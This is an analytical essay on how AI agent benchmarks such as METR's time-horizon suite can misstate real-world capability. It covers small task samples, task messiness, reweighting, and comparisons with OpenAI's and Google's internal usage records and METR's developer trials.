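The evaluator starts by counting the suite's tasks in a table of task length against kind of task. Cells with few or no tasks show where the score has little evidence behind it. *How to game the METR plot* reports part of this count for METR's original suite. It found only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons during 2025. Six of those tasks take more than two hours, and most of the six come from capture-the-flag security contests, in which players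 break into a deliberately weak system.

A success rate from so few tasks is imprecise. Suppose an agent's true rate is 50%, and the agent always passes or always fails any given task. The 95% margin of error is then about 26 points with 14 tasks and 40 points with six. It takes about 100 tasks to bring the margin down to 10 points.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed nearly 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, but its fitted horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Those failures are weak evidence of a limit. With a β of 0.86, the horizon formula gives such an agent a 28% chance on a three-hour task, so it would fail six unrelated ones about 14% of the time. According to the post, Anthropic may also have been cautious about training its models in security, in which case the failures may reflect one missing skill.

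A few tasks can also raise a model's time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, after a correction to the fitting method. When METR dropped the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 passed four of these far more often than Opus 4.5, and its pass rate on one was 100%, up from 0%. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

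Task length and task type are also linked in this suite. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long and asks the agent to optimize something, such as a program's running time. The evaluator therefore can't tell from these results alone whether Opus 4.6 improved at long tasks or at optimization. To separate the two, the suite would need long tasks of other kinds and short optimization tasks.

Fitting a single curve to all tasks lets results on short tasks affect the estimate for long ones. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Removing the failures on easy tasks had made the curve steeper. Evaluators should therefore report the raw success rate for each range of task lengths alongside the horizon, and refit the curve several times,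 leaving out a different kind of task each time.

Adding tasks makes estimates more precise. The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But a suite can have plenty of tasks in every cell and still contain only tidy, well-specified problems.

### Scoring tasks for messiness

To measure how tidy their tasks were, Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and a researcher label the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features. A task gets one point for each feature it has.

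| Factor | A task gets a point if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It represents or comes from a complete real problem, not a simplified part of one |
| Limited resource | Success depends on careful use of something that runs out, such as a fixed number of guesses |
| Hard to reset | The agent can't easily get back to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the score in the first half of the work |
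| Dynamic environment | Important conditions change even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program can't do all the scoring |
| Implicit requirements | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | Missing information about the scoring leaves the agent unsure what to do |
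| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor choices |
| No means of verification | The agent has to work out for itself how to check its answer |
| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent must change part of itself or build itself a new tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
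| Information seeking | The agent must find out things it couldn't have known in advance |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The average task had 3.2 of the 16 messiness features. Among tasks of equal length, each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation in success that length did not.

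These results are weak evidence about work as messy as writing a good research paper, which would score higher for messiness than any task in the suite. Suppose an agent passes half of the tasks of average messiness. If the 8-point drop per feature stayed constant, its success rate on a task scoring 12 would be −21%, which is impossible. If each feature instead reduced the odds of success by the same proportion, the rate would be about 5%. The two rules predict similar success rates for most tasks in the suite, so the suite's results aren't enough to tell which rule, if either, holds for messier tasks.

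The features may also interact. An agent that can't check its answer can still try several approaches if it can start again, but if it can't, one wrong guess may ruin the task. A suite with few messy tasks contains few such combinations, and some features hardly appear.

The same limits apply to the finding that success rates rose by about 40 points in both the messier and the cleaner half of the shorter tasks. If two equal halves have an average messiness score of 3.2 overall, the messier half can't average more than 6.4. The comparison is good evidence against a plateau on slightly messy tasks, but it wouldn't have detected much slower improvement on work that scores 12.

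Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose the factors partly because current models seemed to struggle with them. The estimated penalty may therefore be too large, and it may not apply to much older or newer models. A later result fits this warning. In the 2025 paper, tasks that involve guessing a hidden function from costly queries were among the hardest for their length. Opus 4.5 never succeeded on one such task, but METR reports that Opus 4.6 passed it 83% of the time. Evaluators who use a messiness score should re-estimate the penalty for each generation of agents.

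A feature that looks messy to a person can even help an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the file was called "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. If the hundred or so runs were split evenly between the versions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Still, the example shows why an evaluator should test how a feature affects agents before treating it as a source of difficulty.

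### Reweighting to match the target work

If the suite has too much of one kind of task and too little of another, the evaluator can correct the balance. Let m(g) be the agent's success rate on tasks of kind g, and W(g) the share of the target work that is of that kind. The reweighted success rate is

Σ W(g) · m(g).

The success rates in this example come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents working on their own at the company succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The shares in the table are invented.

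| Kind of task | Success rate | Share of the suite | Share of the target work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 60% | 20% |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Writing code to run models | 25% | 10% | 50% |

The agent scores 60.4% on the suite, but its success rate is 38.8% after reweighting, because the suite contained three times as much of the work the agent does best as it should have.

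The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the suite has 100 tasks, the ten coding tasks now determine half of the result, and each counts fifteen times as much as a monitoring task. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each task's weight, is a standard measure of this loss. Here it is about 35, so the reweighted result is roughly as precise as one from 35 tasks chosen in the right proportions.

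Reweighting fails if a kind of task is missing altogether, because there is no success rate to multiply by its weight. Suppose the suite had no coding tasks. The evaluator might rescale the other two shares to add up to 100%, which gives 52.6%, nearly 14 points too high. Rescaling is accurate only if the agent's success rate on coding equals its average on the other work. Without that assumption, the success rate could be anywhere from 26.3% to 76.3%, because the known tasks contribute 26.3 points and the coding tasks could add from 0 to 50. A range this wide isn't much use for a decision, but it shows how much uncertainty the missing tasks create.

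Selection within each kind of task is harder to notice. If every launching task in a suite comes with complete instructions, but half of the real ones don't, the suite's success rate for launching is too high, and reweighting by kind doesn't correct it. In terms of the covariance identity, reweighting removes only the part of the selection effect that arises between kinds of task. The evaluator could split the tasks further, for instance by clarity of instructions, but every split leaves fewer tasks in each group.

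METR found that removing its family weights changed horizons by less than 10%. This suggests that the balance between task families already in the suite has little effect on the results, but it doesn't test the effect of families missing from the suite.

### Adding a sample of daily work

Filling the remaining gaps requires new tasks, including fuzzy ones. A 2026 proposal is to collect them from engineers and researchers as they work. Before starting a job, the engineer saves the state of the project and writes down the broad intent, then does the work as usual and saves the result. An AI model then expands the note into a specification that an agent can follow and drafts conditions for a model to use in grading, which the engineer checks. Finally, an agent starts from the saved state and attempts the same job.

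The engineer can grade the attempt quickly because they have just dealt with the same problem. One possible standard is whether the agent's work could have replaced the engineer's own. The proposal assumes that grading each attempt would take less than about 5% of the time needed to create the task, or 24 minutes for an eight-hour job.

The 5% figure is plausible only for long jobs. In the repository test, METR's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes per solution, which is 5% of a 70-minute job but 70% of a five-minute one.

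Since the engineers would do the work anyway, new tasks take little extra effort and most of the effort goes into grading. It is therefore better to grade one attempt at each of many tasks than many attempts at a few. Suppose an agent always passes a third of the tasks, never passes another third, and has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Grading one attempt at each of 20 tasks gives a success rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points, compared with 21 points for grading five attempts at each of four tasks.

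Even a fairly large sample of this kind detects only large biases. If an agent scores 60% on the suite and succeeds on 12 of 30 real tasks, the estimated gap is 20 points, but the margin of error on the real tasks alone is about 18 points. An evaluator could conclude that the suite probably overstates the agent's success rate on real tasks, but couldn't say by how much.

The procedure could also reintroduce some of the biases it is meant to remove. The AI model writes the full specification after the job is finished, when the engineer already knows what the problem was. If the original note was "find out why the reports are late" and the specification mentions a slow database query, the agent no longer has to find the cause, which was the hardest part. Running some attempts from the original note alone would show how much this matters. The engineer may also prefer a solution that resembles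 their own. A second grader who hasn't seen the engineer's solution could check for that, but this would cost more.

Abandoned projects would still be missing because they never produce a finished result to compare with, and they may be the fuzziest of all. A saved project also lacks the changes that colleagues make to the real one during the week. According to the proposal, strategy documents and exploratory research would remain hard to grade, except indirectly, as parts of larger projects whose results someone can judge.

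### When the trend survives a biased level

If a suite overstates the time horizon by a constant factor, the measured doubling time is unaffected, but if that factor grows, progress looks too fast. Suppose the true horizon rises from one hour to four in a year, which is two doublings. If the suite overstates it threefold at the start and sixfold at the end, the measured horizon rises from 3 hours to 24. That is three doublings, so the doubling time appears to be four months instead of six.

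The bias can grow even if nobody changes the suite. As agents improve, their horizons move into longer tasks, which in METR's suite are also different kinds of task, so a bias that depends on the kind of task changes over time. Changing the suite can have a similar effect. METR's 2026 revision lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the join between the SWAA and HCAST tasks in METR's suite could explain the apparent acceleration in 2024. SWAA tasks are single steps, while most HCAST tasks require many steps in a row. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate rises by 5 points on single-step tasks and by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on ten-step tasks. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models could solve nearly all the SWAA tasks and were gaining mostly on HCAST. The rate at which models'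 overall scores improved does change at about that point.

The evidence doesn't settle this. Kwa and colleagues measured the trend without the SWAA tasks and found a doubling time of 172 days for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with 207 days for the whole suite since 2019. The difference is within the margin of error. But when they also limited the data to models from 2024, time horizons doubled about every three months. Joining SWAA to the other tasks can't directly explain an acceleration that also appears without SWAA. However, this result comes from very few models, and METR considers it too fragile to extrapolate.

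Many robustness checks don't address this problem. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times barely change when the human times change, but used the same tasks throughout. A better test would be to run each new generation of agents on the same saved projects from daily work. If a new agent gains 20 points on the suite and only 5 on the projects, the bias is probably growing. Reusing the projects removes much of the noise, because hard projects are hard for both generations. However, the engineers would have to keep grading, and their memory of the work would fade.

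### Rankings and distances

Lewis also objects, more basically, that benchmark scores are reasonable evidence about which model is better but don't show by how much. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but nobody would say 50% better. Any claim about the speed of progress depends on the size of the difference between models.

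Lewis gives METR horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the increase between these two models is larger than all earlier progress, but measured in doublings, it is about a tenth of the progress since GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds. The same data can therefore make Opus 4.6 look like a historic leap or a good upgrade, depending on the scale.

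*How to game the METR plot* raises the related suspicion that the exponential trend comes from the S-shaped curve METR fits to each model's results. Its author recovered much the same trend from overall accuracy alone, without knowing which tasks each model had passed. In the discussion of the post, a METR researcher replaced the S-curve with a straight line, and the trend was still exponential. The researcher attributed this to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while models' raw scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

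The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, which is about 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the agent's horizon would bring another 6% of the suite within its reach and add 6 points to its score. Lewis finds the same figure in METR's results. So a score that rises steadily by 6 points a year shows the same progress as a horizon that doubles every year.

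The raw score is worse than the horizon for measuring distances, because the builder's choices affect it directly. If METR had written twice as many tasks of over eight hours, recent models would have gained more points for the same improvement. The horizon depends much less on how many tasks there are of each length, and it has a natural unit. But Lewis argues that the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so an agent that handles tasks twice as long needn't be twice as capable.

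Lewis is right about capability in general, but many practical questions don't require a general capability scale. Someone who wants to know when agents will finish month-long software projects can measure progress in working hours. A manager can count completed jobs, and an agent that completes 50 out of 100 does ten more than one that completes 40. But a gain of ten points on a suite may correspond to two more completed jobs or to twenty.

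The choice of scale also affects the messiness comparison. Suppose success rose from 30% to 70% on the cleaner tasks and from 10% to 50% on the messier ones. Both groups gained 40 percentage points, but the odds of success rose about fivefold on the cleaner tasks and ninefold on the messier ones. Whether the two groups improved "at the same rate" depends on the measure, so it is best to report both the percentage-point gain and the change in odds.

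Task selection is less likely to change the ranking of agents than the gaps between their scores, but it can change the ranking too if agents have different strengths. Suppose one agent completes 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones, while another completes 70% and 60%. On a suite that is 80% checkable, the first agent scores 78% and the second 68%. If only 40% of the target work is checkable, the second agent would complete 64% of it and the first 54%. Reweighting the suite's scores to match the target work would reveal the reversal, provided the suite has enough fuzzy tasks to measure each agent's success rate on them.

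## Comparing suite scores with records of real work

AI companies can study real work through the logs of jobs their own researchers give to agents. OpenAI published two analyses of its logs in 2026, and Google published one. Agents look much less capable in these records than benchmark trends suggest. Some of the difference comes from measuring task length and success in different ways, and some of it is probably real.

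### How OpenAI estimated success

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often agents had succeeded at its researchers' tasks between January and July. An AI agent (an "agentic classifier") looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI counted only tasks with a known outcome, and its chart left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It grouped tasks by the estimated, rather than measured, time a person would need.

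A second report, in November, used data up to October and, according to Naam, an updated method. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The kind of work made a larger difference than the length of the task. The November rates in the reweighting example were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models (inference and serving code). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more rates from the same report, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments in which to train and test models. The highest and lowest of these four rates are 54 points apart, while the rates for the two ranges of task length differ by only 11. Some of the 54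 points may reflect length, since checking on a training run is probably a shorter job than rewriting part of a serving system.

Some independent evidence supports the high rate on technical questions. In September, OpenAI noted that researchers were posting less in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

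Success may not mean the same thing in the two reports. In the September analysis, a person had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report describes its successes as tasks that agents completed on their own. METR's agents get no human help, so the September rates are too high for a fair comparison with METR's suite. But an agent wouldn't necessarily have failed without the intervention, since the researcher may only have answered a question or changed their mind about what they wanted.

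### A rough time horizon for OpenAI's research work

The November rates are enough to estimate a rough time horizon. If we represent each of the two ranges of task length by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the horizon formula fits the October rates with a β of 0.66.

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

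The 50% horizon is fairly well supported because it is close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured. The 80% horizon is an extrapolation to much shorter tasks, so it depends heavily on the slope. If the October rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would more than double to 36 minutes, while the 50% horizon would only rise to 2.4 hours.

This kind of calculation wouldn't work for every record of real work. METR mentions that on SWE-Lancer, the suite of Upwork jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for how long the job would take an engineer. In OpenAI's logs, success does fall as tasks get longer.

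### Naam's comparison

Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmark trends are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and about nine minutes for work inside Google.

Naam's benchmark figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general score for AI models. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points, so a new model's ECI score can be used to estimate its horizon. These estimates work out to about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the record for that company, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long as the record there. Naam also compares the records with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, and finds that its original forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

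The nine-hour and six-hour figures are extrapolations, and a small error in the conversion rate can change them substantially. For a model 20 ECI points above the last one METR tested, the horizon would be 16 times longer at five points per doubling, but ten times longer at six. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although it belongs to another company's model from months earlier.

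METR's measurements are uncertain too. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A gap of 33 is larger than this kind of noise would normally produce, but the difference between 33 and 41 is too small to read much into.

### Whose time each side counts

METR bases its task lengths mostly on how long outsiders take, while the people at OpenAI and Google who assign the work know their own projects. In METR's repository test, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If the companies' estimates reflect how long insiders would take, Naam's ratios need to be divided by a number in that range.

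Naam anticipates this objection. He says that the gap between METR's times and an expert's was thought to be as much as tenfold, and that his ratios are much larger. He is right that dividing them by ten still leaves a difference, but it reduces them to about 3 and 4. Dividing by the full range from the repository test instead leaves ratios of about 2 to 8.

The ratio is probably smaller for long jobs, though. The rough estimate from earlier was that contractors need a fixed 70 minutes plus 2.1 minutes for each minute a maintainer would take. If that is right, a job that takes a contractor nine hours would take a maintainer about 3.6 hours, and a job that takes a maintainer 16 minutes would take a contractor about 1.7 hours.

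| Assumption about insiders and outsiders | Remaining gap, OpenAI | Remaining gap, Google |
|---|---|---|
| Both need the same time | 33 | 41 |
| Insiders are 5 times as fast | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Insiders are 18 times as fast | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Outsiders have a fixed start-up cost; gap in insider time | 13 | 16 |
| Outsiders have a fixed start-up cost; gap in outsider time | 5 | 4 |

The last two rows describe the same situation. The fixed time outsiders need to get started makes short jobs look much more alike in outsider time than in insider time, so the size of the gap depends on whose hours we count. Both rows rest on a very rough estimate, and these numbers could easily be off by a factor of two.

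In September, OpenAI described its task lengths only as the estimated time "a human" would take, without specifying how familiar that person was with the project. If the estimates were for a skilled person new to the project, they are already measured on the same basis as METR's, and the whole gap remains.

Even the smaller gaps matter. On tasks at the length where the benchmark trend predicts 80% success, with a β of 0.86, agents would succeed about 69% of the time if a twofold gap remained and about 40% of the time if an eightfold gap remained. Both gaps are within the factor of ten that Kwa guessed for most software work outside METR's suite, so the records don't contradict METR's account of what its suite represents. They are a much bigger problem for forecasters who treat the suite's horizon as the length of job an agent can take over from an employee.

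### Why the 80% threshold makes the gap look larger

Some requests fail for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as an ambiguous instruction or a broken tool. Suppose 15% of all requests fail in this way. To reach 80% overall, the agent must then complete 94% of the rest. With a β of 0.86, these failures shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of five but the 50% horizon by only about a third.

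Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agent's tools. The adjustment is fair for checking whether the benchmark measures skill correctly, because a suite's builder would have removed such tasks, but it is wrong for a manager who wants to know how often delegation works, because real colleagues write ambiguous requests. Naam says his conclusions would change little with or without the adjustment.

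Mistakes by the classifier have a similar effect. Suppose it wrongly accepts 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 10% of successes. An agent that truly succeeds half the time still gets a measured rate of 50%, because the errors cancel. But an agent now needs a true success rate of 87.5% to get a measured rate of 80%, which cuts the 80% horizon almost in half. METR's scoring programs also make mistakes, but METR repairs faulty tasks when it finds them, and a company can't do that with work that is already finished.

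The 50% horizon is therefore a better basis for comparison. METR's 50% horizons have been four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so nine hours at 80% corresponds to roughly 35 to 53 hours at 50%. That is 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's October rates. Dividing by 5 to 18 to allow for insider knowledge reduces the gap to a factor of about 1 to 5, where 1 means no gap.

The threshold also affects Naam's claim that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. The rough calculation above also shows slow growth at 80%, only 1.3-fold in seven months. At 50%, the horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. Faisal's doubling time of 3.6 months for checkable tasks implies growth of about 3.9-fold over the same period. On these numbers, the gap widened by a factor of 3 at 80%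 and 1.5 at 50%. Naam is probably right that the gap is growing, but much of the speed comes from the choice of threshold.

### How people choose what to delegate

Usage records also have a selection effect. In the covariance identity, π(t) is now the chance that a researcher gives task t to an agent. If researchers mainly delegate tasks they expect the agent to do well, its success rate in the records will be higher than it would be across all their work.

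The choice of tasks also changes as models improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise in success may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The real improvement could have been smaller or larger than the recorded rise. Suppose a team has 100 jobs of two to four hours, half of them easy for agents and half hard.

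| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy jobs | 60% | 90% |
| Success on hard jobs | 10% | 40% |
| Easy jobs delegated | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard jobs delegated | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Success rate in the record | 50% | 65% |
| Success rate if the team delegated everything | 35% | 65% |

The agent improved by 30 points on every kind of job, but the record shows a gain of 15 because the team responded by giving it harder work.

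OpenAI's September analysis contains signs of a shift toward both easier and harder work. OpenAI used Epoch AI's classification of AI research, whose six phases are deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, to sort the text its agents produced. In January most of the text went to research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, which both had high success rates in the November report. But OpenAI also says that researchers now delegate higher-level and longer tasks more often, which should lower success rates.

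A shift between kinds of work is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Moving 10% of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall rate by 5.4 points, even if the model didn't change. To produce the full 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, 43% would have had to move. Researchers may also have chosen easier tasks within each kind, but whether they did can't be determined from the published rates.

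When delegating a task takes little time, people are more willing to try tasks that will probably fail. If writing the request and checking the result take 20 minutes, delegating a three-hour job saves a researcher time on average whenever the chance of success is above 11%, leaving aside the cost of running the agent. A researcher who follows this rule will log many failures and still save time overall. By October, two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak. Infobae describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll can't establish how often agents succeed, but it suggests that a tool with a 46% success rate can still be very useful.

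Some work is never recorded. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text in OpenAI's September analysis. If a researcher decides alone which project to drop, that decision leaves no session for a classifier to judge.

### Tasks with no clear outcome

OpenAI's September analysis excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which reintroduces the preference for checkable tasks. A researcher can easily tell whether a training run started, but may not know for months whether an agent's interpretation of an ambiguous experiment was sound, and may never record that judgment in the session.

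Excluding unclear sessions could change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier can classify 60 of 100 sessions and labels 30 of them successful, for a reported rate of 50%. The true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If agents succeeded in 20% of the unclear sessions, the true rate would be 38%. A company could publish the share of sessions it excluded alongside each success rate, so that readers could work out this range.

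TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The high rate for communication is surprising because communication is harder to check than code. Agents may really be better at writing a status update than at changing a complicated system. Or a communication task may look successful as soon as somebody sends the message, while faulty infrastructure code soon breaks something. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so a classifier may count some tasks as successes too early.

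Excluding uncertain outcomes also affects Naam's comparison. If agents do worse when the outcome is unclear, OpenAI's success rates are higher than they would be for all its research, and the gap between benchmarks and all real research is larger than Naam calculated. The exclusions also make OpenAI's record more like METR's suite, so the record is more useful for checking the suite's horizon but less useful for predicting how a whole research project would go.

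### Google and Anthropic

Google's data provide a second, limited case. Naam describes Google's chart as very similar to OpenAI's but covering only one time period, so it can't show whether the gap is growing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with AI automating some components while people remain involved. AI could still have quite high success on individual tasks, because the parts that nobody has automated limit the speed of the whole project.

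Google's shorter horizon may also reflect its model rather than benchmarks in general. Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reports that, before Gemini 4 launched, unnamed insiders said it did well on benchmarks but less well when employees used it. Google disputed this, and another employee denied that the model struggles with messy coding tasks. Anonymous impressions on both sides can't show who is right, but if the critics were, some of the 41-fold gap would be due to this one model.

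Naam uses little data from Anthropic, the natural third case, because, he says, the company hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's. METR did see internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and its report contains two other kinds of evidence about real work. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company equally. For example, someone who works 12 times as fast on a fifth of their job finishes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast.

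The other evidence is METR's judgement, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training. Neither result gives a success rate by task length, so they can't be compared with a time horizon. Outsiders can check METR's reasoning only to a limited extent because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

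### METR's trials with developers

A randomised trial avoids one weakness of usage records because researchers, not users, decide when people may use AI. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI tools. Those tools dated from early 2025, so the result is out of date, but it is still a useful example of how AI with decent benchmark scores can slow people down.

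As a simple model of how this can happen, suppose a developer gives an agent a three-hour job, spends some time on instructions and review, and does the job by hand if the agent fails.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Time for instructions and review | Expected total | Change from three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 60 minutes | 3.3 hours | 10% slower |
| 23% | 30 minutes | 2.8 hours | 6% faster |
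| 46% | 30 minutes | 2.1 hours | 29% faster |

The first two rows have the same success rate and opposite results. We therefore can't predict a speed-up from a success rate unless we also know how long it takes to write instructions and recognise a failure. The model also leaves out partly finished work, which a developer can often build on.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says data from a follow-up study suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, and they might have had to do any task they submitted without it.

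METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data show. To see why, suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would cut the time by half on four of them and by 10% on the other six, for an average saving of 26%. If the developer submits only the six, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of 10%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but the trial can't measure the saving on tasks the developer kept back.

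This selection makes the agent look worse, whereas selection in ordinary work often makes it look better. Developers who expect AI to do a job well are more likely to give it to an agent in daily use and less likely to submit it to a trial. This tends to raise success rates in the logs and lower the speed-ups measured in trials, and both distortions can grow as people come to rely on AI.

Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. A developer who needs two hours to do each of three tasks by hand might run agents on all three at once and finish in two hours. Each task still took two hours from start to finish, so the agents would appear to save no time, even though the developer got three times as much done. METR is looking at alternatives such as automated analysis of agents' transcripts. This could handle parallel work better, but transcripts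 exist only for the tasks people chose to delegate, so it would have the same selection effects as OpenAI's records.

### Which comparisons are like for like

The fairest comparison in these data is between kinds of work within the same analysis in OpenAI's report, where the figures are 79% for monitoring runs and 25% for serving code. Differences in length and in what researchers chose to delegate could explain part of this 54-point gap, but probably not most of it.

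Comparing OpenAI's March and October rates is a fair way to see how often its researchers got what they asked for. The comparison is a weaker measure of how much the models improved, because the requests changed too. The September and November series shouldn't be joined, because the method changed.

Naam's figures of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google don't show that OpenAI has the better agents. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward, and the two companies have different code, different researchers and possibly different ideas of what counts as success. Even for the same model, two measures of professional work can give very different success rates, as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do.

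A METR horizon is comparable with a company's record only when both use the same success threshold, count the same people's time and treat human help the same way. No published comparison meets all three conditions. Roughly correcting for the first two reduces the gap for OpenAI from 33 to somewhere between 1 and 5 if METR's ratio holds for long jobs, but the gap remains above that range if it doesn't.

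Speed-ups from a trial and success rates from a log measure different things, and converting one to the other requires data on how long people spend giving instructions and checking results.

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty about task times with fairly little work. It could pick 50 logged tasks at random, including some with uncertain outcomes, and have both a researcher who knows the project and a skilled outsider do each one from the same starting point. If the insider averaged three hours per task and the outsider perhaps six, this would take about 450 hours. The measured times would show how far off the classifier's estimates are and replace a conversion factor that is currently based on four small issues in METR's own code.
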